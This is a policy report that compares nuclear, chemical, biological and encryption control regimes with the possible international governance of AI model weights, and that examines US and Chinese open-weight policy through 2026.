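Diplomacy has not restored inspectors' access. On 24 June 2026, the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, indicated that inspectors would visit the enrichment sites under an interim US-Iran agreement, but Tehran said they would visit only after a final agreement, according to AP's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026). On 9 September the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Russia and China voted against the resolution, and either can veto any action in the Security Council.

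In November the agency still could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use. It urged Iran to let inspectors back in gradually, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the agency could not demand access to the damaged sites until it condemned the attacks on them (Republic World's *Iran Sets Condition For IAEA Nuclear Inspections* (2026)).

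The Board took 454 days to report a violation it had already found. It put off the report three times, according to ABP Live. Some of that delay may have been sensible, since governments were trying to negotiate and a report was unlikely to produce action. But the delay shows how slowly such a body can move even when its inspectors have done their job.

### Chemical weapons and the inspection nobody requested

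The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, is fairer than the NPT in one respect, because it bans chemical weapons for every member, including the great powers. Members declare their stockpiles and destroy them while OPCW inspectors watch. Inspectors also visit ordinary chemical plants, because many of the ingredients of chemical weapons have civilian uses.

The destruction of declared chemical weapons has been a success. Eight countries declared a total of more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. Russia finished destroying its share in 2017, and the United States destroyed the last of the declared stocks in July 2023. Both countries finished years late, but the OPCW could measure their progress tonne by tonne.

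The convention also has a strong tool for finding undeclared weapons, the challenge inspection. Any member can demand one at any site in another member's territory, and the accused country may not refuse. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council votes within 12 hours to stop it. The accused country can protect unrelated secrets, but it must let inspectors into the area within 108 hours of their arrival in the country.

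No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention requested a challenge inspection in its first 25 years. A government that requests one may reveal its intelligence, prompt a demand for an inspection in return, or be embarrassed if inspectors find nothing. The possibility of an inspection may still deter some cheating, though nobody can measure that. The ISIA draft treaty would make such inspections harder to start, because a majority of its council must vote in favour.

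Syria is the OPCW's hardest case. In August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes, and Syria joined the convention under a US-Russian agreement. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and ships had carried the last of them out of the country by June 2014, which few people had thought possible during a civil war.

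But Syria had not declared everything, and chemical attacks continued. A joint team from the UN and the OPCW blamed the government for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Russia blocked the renewal of the team's mandate later that year. OPCW members responded in 2018 by voting, over Russian objections, to let the organisation identify attackers itself. In January 2023, its investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had dropped chlorine on Douma in April 2018, killing 43 people.

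That finding came nearly five years after the attack. It gave survivors an authoritative record, but the OPCW's main penalty had been to suspend Syria's voting rights in 2021. The inspectors got much better access only after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. They suspected more than 100 sites of having some link to chemical weapons, far more than his government had declared.

### How much credit inspectors deserve

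Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy feared. South Africa secretly built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the NPT in 1991. IAEA inspectors then checked its records and accounted for the nuclear material. Belfield reports that most assessments find the agency remarkably successful at building agreement on safeguards and monitoring compliance, and rejects the charge that it has failed.

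Other factors besides inspections also limited the spread of nuclear weapons. West Germany and Japan relied on American protection, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to give up work that could have led to a bomb. Many other countries had no strong reason to want a weapon, or could not afford one. Export controls made the equipment harder to buy. In Libya, American and British intelligence uncovered a secret nuclear programme that inspectors had missed, and the government gave it up in December 2003.

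No one can know how many more countries would have built nuclear weapons without the IAEA. Safeguards probably helped most where a government was undecided or feared its neighbours. Argentina and Brazil, for example, set up a joint inspectorate in 1991 and also opened their plants to the IAEA, which made it easier for each to believe that the other was not building a bomb. Inspections did much less to stop a government that had already decided to accept almost any hardship to get one.

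The OPCW deserves more direct credit for the destruction of chemical weapons stockpiles, since its inspectors watched it happen. But the largest owners had their own reasons to cooperate, because the weapons were dangerous to store and of limited use to countries with nuclear arms. Frontier AI models are valuable to the companies and governments that have them, so an AI agency could not expect them to give up the models as willingly.

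### Countable material and copyable files

The biggest difference between plutonium and model weights is that a thief can copy weights and leave the original in place. A stocktake could show that 8 kg of plutonium had been taken from a store, but it would find nothing missing after someone copied a file of weights.

| | Plutonium | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Making more | Needs a reactor and a plant to separate the plutonium | Needs only a copying command |
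| Evidence of a theft | A shortfall that inspectors can measure | Perhaps a record of the transfer |
| Amount that matters | About 8 kg for one weapon | One complete copy |
| Time before someone can use it | Days to months, depending on its form | As long as it takes to download and start the model |
| Who gains from one diversion | One government or group | Everyone, if the copy becomes public |
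| Correction afterwards | Inspectors can recover or lock up the material | Governments can delete only the copies they find |

Belfield, who supports an AI agency, replies that inspectors could monitor a training run much as they monitor uranium enrichment, because training is a tangible process even if the trained model is not. Chips may even be easier to control than nuclear equipment, because many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each type of dual-use item on the nuclear suppliers' list has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide.

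This is a good argument for inspecting training, but it does not extend to the finished model. Enriched uranium remains scarce after it leaves the plant because its owner cannot copy it, whereas anyone who has a model's weights can.

Inspectors could try to treat unpublished weights like plutonium in a vault. The developer would declare every copy and keep each one on a sealed server, with devices recording any transfer. That might work for a model in storage, but it would be much harder for a closed model in daily use, since the company may need copies on thousands of machines in several countries. A monthly check can be enough for plutonium, but the seals on these servers would have to raise an alarm immediately, because a developer or thief could upload a large model in about an hour.

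An international body would have to deter open publication of weights as well as secret copying. The IAEA tries to deter hidden violations by making early discovery likely, but the risk of discovery would not deter a developer that releases weights publicly. Deterrence would then depend on how governments responded. Government response is the weakest part of the record, as North Korea, Iran and Syria all showed.

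In the disputed release, an agency with the IAEA's powers would probably find nothing wrong. A would declare the training run and the finished model, inspectors would confirm that the declaration was accurate, and the developer would publish on day 30. The IAEA checks whether material has gone where the country said it would, but B wants to know whether the model is too dangerous to publish. To settle that, an agency would need a rule on dangerous capabilities or the power to refuse a licence, and it could copy neither from the IAEA.

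If A refused to let the inspectors in, the agency would act no faster. The Board's delay over Iran lasted 454 days, about 15 times as long as B has. Even the OPCW's challenge inspection allows 108 hours before inspectors enter a site, and the developer needs only one hour to release the weights. Inspectors might find that A's declaration was accurate but that the weights were already on the internet.

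A single undetected release may defeat the agency's purpose, depending on the model. If the released model is much weaker than those the agency has stopped, the agency has still kept the most dangerous ones out of public hands. The agency may also gain time for defenders, as the freeze in North Korea did for diplomats. But inspectors could confirm each year that the same North Korean reactor was still shut, and they would have nothing comparable to check once weights were published.

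An AI agency would need notice well before a model's weights are published. Nuclear inspectors usually have weeks or months between the diversion of material and a finished weapon, which gives them time to raise the alarm. For a model, the comparable period is the training run and the testing that follows. Before testing ends, the developer's government would have to declare the plan to publish and make the developer wait.

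## What happened when governments and international bodies tried to restrict published knowledge

Published model weights are more like a scientific paper than like plutonium, because anyone can copy them and nobody can recall them. Governments have tried several times to control information of this kind, including encryption software and research on dangerous viruses. International bodies took part in some of these efforts but had no power to forbid publication.

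### Two papers on bird flu

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, announced that his team had produced a form of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between mammals. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin-Madison had a similar result. H5N1 rarely infects people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. The teams' papers could help health officials recognise a dangerous strain in nature, but they might also help someone make one.

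The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both teams. It learned how sensitive the results were only when the scientists submitted their papers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*. Fouchier had chosen *Science*, an American journal, and Kawaoka had chosen *Nature*, a British one. Each laboratory was in a different country from its journal, which made it harder for any one government to control publication.

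The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, to review the papers. In December 2011 the board unanimously advised publishing the main findings without the details needed to repeat the experiments. The US health department passed this advice to the journals as "non-binding" recommendations, in a statement reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, confirms that the board had no legal authority over publication. The health department had no legal authority over the journals either, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the department had once tried and failed to persuade a journal not to publish a paper.

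Both journals waited anyway. Their editors agreed to consider leaving out the details if researchers who needed them could still get them, according to the NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012). In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues also agreed to pause this kind of experiment for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

The World Health Organization (WHO) then brought 22 participants to Geneva for a two-day meeting in February. They agreed that publishing shortened papers was not workable. Nobody had a system for giving the missing details only to selected scientists around the world, and some participants thought a knowledgeable scientist could work those details out. The participants preferred full publication, after a safety review and an effort to explain the research to the public. The NSABB's chair, Paul Keim, and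 Anthony Fauci, a senior NIH official, did not support full publication, according to CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication*.

The WHO also had to protect an agreement that its members adopted in 2011, under which countries share samples of flu viruses and expect to benefit from the research. The Congressional Research Service warned that some countries might become less willing to share samples if others restricted the results. The international meeting favoured openness and the national board favoured restriction, although people who want an international arbiter for AI often expect it to be more cautious than national governments. An AI body made up mostly of countries that import models might well favour openness too.

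In late March the American board reviewed revised versions and reversed its advice. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after some clarifications. The majority thought the papers would not immediately enable misuse and could improve monitoring of the virus. They also worried that withholding the results would damage international cooperation. The government told the board that it still hadn't found a secure way to share the details selectively.

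The six dissenters had the same paper and classified briefing as the majority, but concluded that Fouchier's results could be misused in the near term. The NSABB later wrote that such assessments depend on "informed but subjective judgments". The two institutes in the disputed release could easily disagree in the same way.

The US government accepted the new advice on 20 April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, about eight months after the board began its review. *Nature* had commissioned its own assessment of the risks, and its editors decided not to consider removing key details from future papers.

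### The government that could say no

The Dutch government had the strongest claim to a veto over either paper. EU law requires a licence to export certain "dual-use" technology, which has both civilian and military uses, from the EU. In April 2012 the government ruled that Fouchier needed one to send his manuscript to *Science*. Enemark (2017), in *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations*, calls this the first time anyone in Europe had needed an export permit to submit a paper to an international journal. The maximum penalty for a deliberate breach was six years in prison or a fine of €78,000.

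The Dutch government had not planned to use export law this way. Slides on the case published by UNODA (2021), the UN's disarmament office, report that the American debate surprised Dutch officials and that they saw a licence as the only instrument available. Fouchier at first refused to apply, saying "We simply will never apply for an export permit on a scientific manuscript," according to CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. He then applied under protest, and the government granted the licence on 27 April.

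The minister said he had taken into account the American board's advice and the US government's decision to follow it. So advice with no legal force influenced the one government that might have stopped Fouchier's paper. An international AI adviser could have similar influence if the developer's government had a licensing law and was willing to consider its advice.

Fouchier's side went to court over whether he had needed a licence. EU rules exempt information "in the public domain" and "basic scientific research", and he claimed both exemptions. In September 2013 a court in Haarlem rejected both claims. It found that his results were not yet public because he had gone beyond known methods, and that his work was not basic research because it had a practical goal. It also reasoned that governments could not meet their duty to prevent the spread of biological weapons if scientists decided for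 themselves which research was exempt.

An appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling in mid-2015 without deciding whether the law applied. The court held that Fouchier had no remaining legal interest in the case because he already had his licence. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) interprets the appeal ruling to mean that the lower court should never have taken up the case. After more than three years, the legal question was still unsettled. The government told parliament that the licensing system remained in place, according to Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch state's official record.

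### Control before the experiment

The dispute persuaded American officials to act earlier. In March 2012 the government told its agencies to review research on a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins before a paper was ready, and to reduce the risks of publication where they could. NIH checked 785 projects and judged that ten needed special precautions. Because the government paid for these scientists' work, its agencies could influence them by refusing grants or attaching conditions.

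Epstein points out that the American policies on such research, including one from 2024, cover only work the government funds. Extending them to private research would take new regulations or legislation. Most developers of powerful open-weight models are private companies, so a government would need a law on training or release to get comparable influence over them. Like the proposals to license training, the American policies try to settle the question before anyone has a result to publish. But grant reviewers can't always predict what an experiment will find, and regulators can't predict everything a model will be able to do.

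### What the WHO controls about smallpox

The WHO has much more influence over research on smallpox. It declared the disease eradicated in 1980, and laboratories around the world destroyed their samples of the virus or handed them over. Only two laboratories now hold the virus with the WHO's approval, one in the United States and one in Russia. WHO teams inspect both for safety. Since 1999 a WHO committee has reviewed proposals for research with the live virus.

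The WHO also limits who may have the virus's genetic material. Other laboratories may hold no more than a fifth of it and may not pass on what they receive without permission. Nobody may recreate the whole virus. These international rules on research are unusually detailed, but the WHO cannot fine or prosecute a scientist who breaks them, so it relies on governments to do so. The United States, for example, made unauthorised production or possession of the virus a crime in 2004.

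Governments have cooperated partly because few scientists need the smallpox virus and few people would defend letting it spread. Even so, the WHO's member states chose June 1999 as the date to destroy the last stocks, then postponed it, and have not been able to agree on a new one. Both laboratories still have the virus. The controls also missed some forgotten vials, which American officials reported finding in 2014. Epstein notes that these should have been removed or destroyed 35 years earlier.

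A Canadian experiment exposed a wider gap in oversight. David Evans and his colleagues at the University of Alberta made a synthetic version of horsepox, an animal virus related to smallpox, while working on a smallpox vaccine. Evans told the WHO's committee about it in November 2016, after the work was done. The journal *PLOS ONE* published the paper in January 2018, after its own reviewers decided that the benefits outweighed the risks.

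Critics argued that the paper would make it easier to recreate smallpox. Evans replied that someone would have done the work eventually and that governments needed to know it was possible. The team had worked on a different virus, so the WHO's smallpox rules did not require them to get approval. The committee could discuss the experiment and recommend closer oversight, but it had no power to stop publication.

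An international AI body would have the same difficulty if it banned the release of one named model, because another developer could publish a model with similar capabilities or a paper explaining how to build one. A rule based on capabilities would cover more models, but officials would have to agree on the test results.

### The encryption disputes

Encryption software scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them. At the start of the 1990s, the US government treated strong encryption software as a munition and required a licence to export it. Intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign communications, and police later worried about being unable to read criminals' messages.

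In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy. Other people put it on the internet, and it soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then people in many countries had the program, and a conviction would not have removed it from their computers.

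The rules treated the same information differently depending on its form. In 1994 the State Department told an engineer, Phil Karn, that he could freely export a textbook containing encryption code. It then ruled that a disk containing the same code was a munition. Zimmermann's supporters used this distinction to export later versions of his program legally. They printed the code in books and shipped them to Europe, where volunteers scanned the pages to rebuild the software.

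The controls had more effect on companies. American firms sold foreign customers weaker versions of products such as web browsers, because a large company could not ignore a licensing rule. Ordinary users abroad therefore had worse security for several years, while anyone who cared enough could find a strong program for free. An order to commercial hosts might similarly keep a banned AI model from ordinary users but not from determined ones.

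Courts also began to limit the government's power. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, sued in 1995 because he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. Judges ruled that source code, the human-readable form of a program, was protected speech and that the licensing system was unconstitutional. An appeals panel agreed in May 1999, but the court withdrew that ruling so that it could rehear the case. The government relaxed the rules in January 2000, before it had to defend them at the rehearing. Programmers could now publish encryption source code if they notified officials.

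Those rulings don't settle whether the US Constitution protects model weights, and the Supreme Court has not ruled on the question. Bernstein's argument centered on the fact that programmers read and discuss source code. Nobody can read a trillion weights the same way, so a court might consider them closer to a working machine. A developer could answer that researchers study weights and use them to communicate results.

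### Why export law usually exempts what is public

Many countries coordinate their export controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which 33 governments founded in 1996. The members agree by consensus on lists of weapons and dual-use technology. Each government then applies the lists through its own law and decides which exports to allow. The arrangement has no inspectors or court, and one member cannot veto another's export. Russia and the United States are members, but China is not.

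The lists exempt technology and software "in the public domain", which means that people can pass them on without restriction. Copyright alone doesn't remove the exemption. The exemption exists because a licence can't keep a foreign buyer from getting something that is already freely available, and because governments want scientists to share ordinary research. It did not stop the United States from setting stricter rules of its own for public encryption software during the encryption disputes.

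A paper or set of weights that is already online is clearly public, but the exemption may not cover the upload that first makes it public. The Haarlem court treated Fouchier's new results as outside the public domain until he published them. If other courts took the same view, and a government put weights on its control list, a developer could need a licence for the first upload even though everyone could copy the file freely afterwards.

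American law restricts publishers less. It generally requires no export licence for posting information that anyone can read, or for fundamental research that scientists intend to share. But according to the Congressional Research Service, research no longer counts as fundamental, and may need a licence, if a government grant requires officials to review the results for security before publication.

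In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration applied export controls to model weights for the first time. The rule would have required developers to get a licence before sending the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to many foreign destinations. It exempted all published weights because officials judged that the benefits of open-weight models outweighed the risks at the time. They could still reach a different judgment about stronger models.

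The rule also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open-weight one, because an adversary would have no reason to steal it. Each stronger open release, including a Chinese one, could therefore have exempted more American closed models. China's draft export rules of October 2026 also promise special treatment for open-source technology.

If this rule had applied in country A when its developer planned the disputed release, the developer might have needed a licence to send the weights privately to one company in B. But it could have published them for everyone, including the criminals B feared, without asking anyone.

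On 13 May 2025, two days before companies would have had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The rule therefore provides no evidence about whether the government could have kept closed weights in the United States. The administration still had broader export powers and used them in its June 2026 order against Anthropic.

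### How far the comparison goes

| Who acted | Power over publication | How long it took | Did the information come out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSABB and US health department, on bird flu | Advice only | About three months from the first advice to its reversal | Yes, in revised papers |
| WHO meeting, on bird flu | Advice only | Two days | Yes, as most participants preferred |
| Dutch government, on bird flu | A veto backed by criminal penalties, which Fouchier disputed | Weeks for the licence, over three years for the court cases | Yes, with a licence |
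| WHO, on smallpox and horsepox | Rules that governments enforce on smallpox, advice only on horsepox | 14 months from Evans's report to publication | Yes for horsepox; nobody is known to have recreated smallpox |
| US government, on encryption | A veto backed by criminal penalties | About nine years until it relaxed the rules | Yes, soon after the first release |
| Wassenaar members | No joint veto; each government enforces its own rules | In operation since 1996 | Public information is exempt |
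| US government, on model weights | A veto over private exports only | Withdrawn after four months | Published weights were exempt |

No international body in these cases had a veto over publication, so the cases cannot show whether such a veto would work. They also offer little evidence about national vetoes, because no government firmly refused publication before the first copy got out. The Dutch government approved Fouchier's paper, and the investigation into Zimmermann's encryption program began after the program was in circulation.

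The bird flu dispute shows that advice can delay publication when few people control the information and all of them agree to wait. The scientists and both journals waited for months without a legal order. But a company that wants to publish weights doesn't need a journal to accept them, and it may lose customers to a competitor while it waits.

These cases may also make secrecy look less effective than it is, because they became famous through public disputes. In 1940, American physicists began withholding papers on nuclear fission with the cooperation of journals, and they kept much of their work out of print during the war. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on fission and warned Stalin that they were probably building a bomb. The American physicists also shared a wartime purpose that competing AI companies in rival countries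 lack.

Published weights are in one respect easier to misuse than a paper, because someone who downloads a model gets a working system, while a reader of Fouchier's paper still needed a laboratory and considerable skill. That strengthens the case for acting before publication, though it doesn't make a ban easier to enforce.

AI developers can also offer the controlled services described earlier, whose users never receive the weights and so cannot pass them on. The virologists had no such option. Enemark complains that the Dutch government could only refuse a licence or allow full publication, and he proposes permits to send sensitive results to named recipients. Each recipient would still learn the details and could pass them on.

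## How the United States and China use open-weight releases

The United States and China see open-weight models as an advantage as well as a danger, whereas officials treated encryption software and bird flu research mainly as dangers. Each country hopes to gain influence when others adopt the models its companies publish. Most leading developers are in the United States or China, so an international body would have to deal with governments that often want releases to go ahead.

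### What a state gains when others build on its models

Open-weight models attract users partly because they are cheap to run. The Manhattan Institute explains that competition among the companies that host them pushes the price towards the cost of computing. Suppose a closed model costs $10 per million tokens, while hosts of a similar open model spend $2 on computing. A host that charges $8 will lose customers to one that charges $5, and the price will keep falling until it is just above $2. The closed model's developer then has to cut its price or offer something clearly better.

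Publishing model weights can hurt a rival country whose companies rely on selling access to closed models to pay for the next ones. The release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026 undermined investors' confidence that the American lead would last, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. It also raised questions about billions of dollars of spending on data centres. But Chinese companies also gave up revenue as they gained users and brand recognition, ChinaTalk notes.

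Wide adoption may also bring influence over technical standards, because programmers write tools for the models that most people use. Rogin and Frankel warn in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* that Beijing could shape safety rules and political assumptions in software that governments, hospitals and banks use for decades. A hospital that has tested and fine-tuned one company's model does have a reason to take that company's next version, since switching means repeating the work. But decades seems too long, given that Meta's early lead among government-backed projects did not stop new ones from choosing Qwen in 2025.

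A government can't take back a published model, so its leverage comes from being able to withhold the next version, which users may want.

### What the adoption figures count

Adoption figures can measure how much text models process, how often people or programs download their files, or how many modified versions people upload. Rogin and Frankel give a share of text for OpenRouter. *GT Voice: Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, an opinion piece in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites a share for Vercel, whose AI Gateway passes requests from software to many models. Researchers from MIT and Hugging Face have compared downloads by country.

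| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models had close to 60% of tokens on OpenRouter in August 2026 | Text processed through one marketplace | Purchases made directly from developers, and private copies |
| Open-weight models from all countries had 54% of tokens on Vercel's gateway on 25 August 2026 | One day's use of one service | The same, and every other day |
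| Chinese models had about 17% of Hugging Face downloads in the year to August 2025, and American ones about 16% | Requests for the files | Downloads from other sites, and whether anyone used the model |
| Qwen was the base for roughly 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face | Modified versions that people uploaded | Private versions, and how many people use each one |

The token figures are the most recent, but they probably overstate Chinese models' market position. Large customers of OpenAI and Anthropic often buy directly from the companies, so OpenRouter doesn't record that use. Rogin and Frankel also report that developers choose Chinese models for large batches of routine work. A company might sort a million emails with a cheap Chinese model and check its ten most important contracts with an expensive American one. The Chinese model would process nearly all of the company's tokens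 but account for a much smaller share of its spending.

Daily figures can also change quickly. For example, open-weight models' share on Vercel fell from 62% to 54% in three days. The longer trend on OpenRouter is more convincing, because Chinese models' share nearly tripled between January and August.

Download and derivative counts are no better as measures of influence. One company's software can download the same file many times, and a derivative can be anything from a national language model to a student's experiment. The download figures also end almost a year before Moonshot published Kimi K3.

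### American support for open models

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration said that open models could become global standards in some areas of business and research, and that they therefore had "geostrategic value" (quoted in Rogin and Frankel). The administration left each developer to decide whether to publish its models, and proposed to help start-ups and universities get computing power. It also asked CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to check Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points.

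OpenAI released its two gpt-oss models less than two weeks later. They were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019, and their licence let anyone modify them and use them commercially. The smaller one could run on a good laptop. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, presented the release as a chance for the world to build on American technology and democratic values.

The Manhattan Institute argues that American companies publish open models as one-off gestures, so developers can't rely on them for the next version. The leading laboratories rarely publish even their older models, partly because they fear that competitors will train on the models' outputs.

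### The August 2026 testing decision

At a closed-door White House meeting on 4 August 2026, officials told American AI companies that the government's new voluntary safety tests would not cover open-weight models. The tests follow a June executive order from President Trump that lets the government examine certain models in the 30 days before release.

News reports differ on which open models the exemption covers. The Straits Times, using a Bloomberg story, reported that Chinese open-weight models would be exempt from testing. Hess described an exemption for American ones, while The Business Times' *Trump advisers tell AI firms open-weight models will not be put through safety tests*, a Reuters story, described one for open-weight models in general. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) could reconcile these accounts. It reports that the framework applies only to closed American models with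 the most advanced cyber capabilities, which would exclude every open-weight model, regardless of its developer's country. The framework is unpublished, so all of these accounts rely on unnamed people who knew about the meeting.

Leaving out Chinese models makes some practical sense. The US government can't make Moonshot submit a model to a voluntary American test, and CAISI can download the weights after publication and test them without permission. This argument is much weaker for American open-weight models, because only a test before publication could lead anyone to stop the release. Xinhua reports that exempt models might face review later if their capabilities jump, but that would be too late to prevent the release of any model already online.

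National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said the administration wanted to support American open-source AI. He argued that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be obsolete within 48 hours. Five Democratic senators wanted Congress to make testing permanent for the most advanced American models. They warned that opaque, case-by-case restrictions on American systems would make Chinese alternatives look cheaper and more predictable.

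If country A in the disputed release had adopted the American framework, its institute would not have had to examine the model. Country A's government would then have had no test results of its own when country B presented its results.

In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models, impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

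### Competing with Chinese models

Washington has also considered restricting American companies' access to Chinese open models. In July 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the government had evidence that Moonshot had improperly distilled American models to build Kimi K3. Shepard and Eastland reported in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had raised the possibility of sanctions over distillation, and that Beijing had promised reprisals if the United States penalised Chinese AI companies.

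Export officials have concentrated on computing power instead. A rule released on 16 November 2026 requires suppliers to have a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will give a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of computing power, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The limit is equivalent to about 760 H100 chips. The rule may slow the training of future Chinese models, but it does not restrict the publication of their weights.

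The same rule formally rescinded the Biden administration's controls on closed model weights, which officials had already stopped enforcing. This removed the US export threshold of 10^26 FLOP for weights one month after China proposed the same number.

By early September, Congress had advanced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which would encourage the adoption of American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race with China* (2026). Its sponsor, Representative Gabe Evans, says it addresses national security and economic risks from models made by foreign adversaries. Global Times accuses the bill's supporters of double standards, but it describes a requirement for public warnings about Chinese models, not a ban on using them. Such warnings might persuade a bank to choose an American model,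 but only if a good one is available.

Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that the United States should make safer open-weight models a national priority or risk leaving the field to China. The leading laboratories already want Congress to give them antitrust protection when they cooperate against theft and distillation. To increase the supply of safer open-weight models, the Manhattan Institute proposes giving that protection only to laboratories that promise regular open releases.

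The institute acknowledges that few models would be suitable. A model would have to be strong enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and unlikely to expose the company's most valuable methods. If a similar Chinese model were already public, an American release would add little danger, but it would do little to put the United States ahead. A clearly stronger model would attract more users, but it would be much harder to decide whether it was safe to release.

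The bargain could also conflict with an international arbiter's decisions. A laboratory that had promised Congress regular releases might lose its antitrust protection if the arbiter blocked one. Congress could write an exception, but that would let a foreign decision excuse an American company from a duty under American law.

### What China's draft would control

China's leaders have promoted open models for longer than US leaders have, and with fewer public disagreements. In August 2025 the government encouraged universities to give students academic credit for contributing to open-source projects. Rogin and Frankel report that in July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". China's leaders could support this and still want some control over the most advanced technology.

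On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of restricted exports. The proposal would ban exports of six of the AI technologies and require licences for the other 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an article by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

One of the 17 covers the core technology of large models, including weights, source code, model design and methods for training or running models more efficiently. A model would need to meet only one of three tests.

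| Test | Chinese models that met it in October 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10^26 FLOP of training | None; the largest used about 2×10^25 | Misses strong models that need less computation |
| At least 2 trillion parameters | Four, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max | A developer can build a slightly smaller model |
| Among the global top ten on certain measures | Depends on the ranking | The ministries have not chosen a ranking body |

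The table draws on ChinaTalk's analysis of the draft, which used Epoch's estimates for the first two tests. Parameters are essentially the same as weights. The second test covers more Chinese models because their developers, short of advanced chips, often use mixture of experts, a design in which only a small part of the network processes each token. One Qwen model has 2.4 trillion parameters but, as its name indicates, uses about 95 billion at a time. If Alibaba trained it on 40 trillion tokens, the rule of thumb used earlier gives about 2.3×10^25 FLOP, less than a quarter of the compute threshold. A model of the same size that used every parameter for every token would need 25 times as much compute.

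The top-ten test is the hardest to predict. It could cover a model that ranks highly for overall performance, specialised work, usage, training efficiency or safety. A developer might therefore need a licence because its model is unusually safe. The test might also cover tools that run a leading model. Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, gives the example of DeepInfer, which DeepSeek published four days after the announcement. DeepInfer helps models run more efficiently, and it supports a DeepSeek model that ranked first for usage on OpenRouter at the time.

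The proposed bans are narrower. They include tools that use AI to generate malicious code and evade detection, if the tools reach certain performance levels and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. China would also ban exports of models trained on "core data", its most sensitive legal category of data.

### The exemption, the automatic licence and the register

The ministries propose to exempt AI technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers, so anyone could keep sharing existing versions of Qwen or Kimi K3. But the exemption does not clearly cover a model's first release. ChinaTalk points out that this gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules become final.

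China's commerce ministry proposes an automatic licence for new open-source releases. Xie and Huang (2026) reported in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* that, according to the ministry's spokesperson, exporters could basically report a release and go ahead at once. Colville notes that China has no established procedure for automatic technology licences. It has issued automatic licences for imported goods since 2004, and those usually take ten working days.

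China's ordinary export licence would be a poor fit for open weights, because a company that publishes weights for everyone has no buyer to negotiate with. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), an exporter must get initial approval, which can take 30 working days, before it negotiates seriously with a foreign buyer. It then signs a contract and waits up to 15 more working days for the licence.

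A company that lets foreigners use a restricted model through an app or online service would not need a licence. This makes sense if Beijing wants to stop foreigners from obtaining the technology itself. It also gives companies a small reason to prefer closed models, because they could sell access abroad without reporting anything under these rules.

The ministry has promised more help with technology exports to members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. That could matter for private transfers, but open weights are available to members and non-members alike, so Beijing cannot reward the countries that joined by publishing them.

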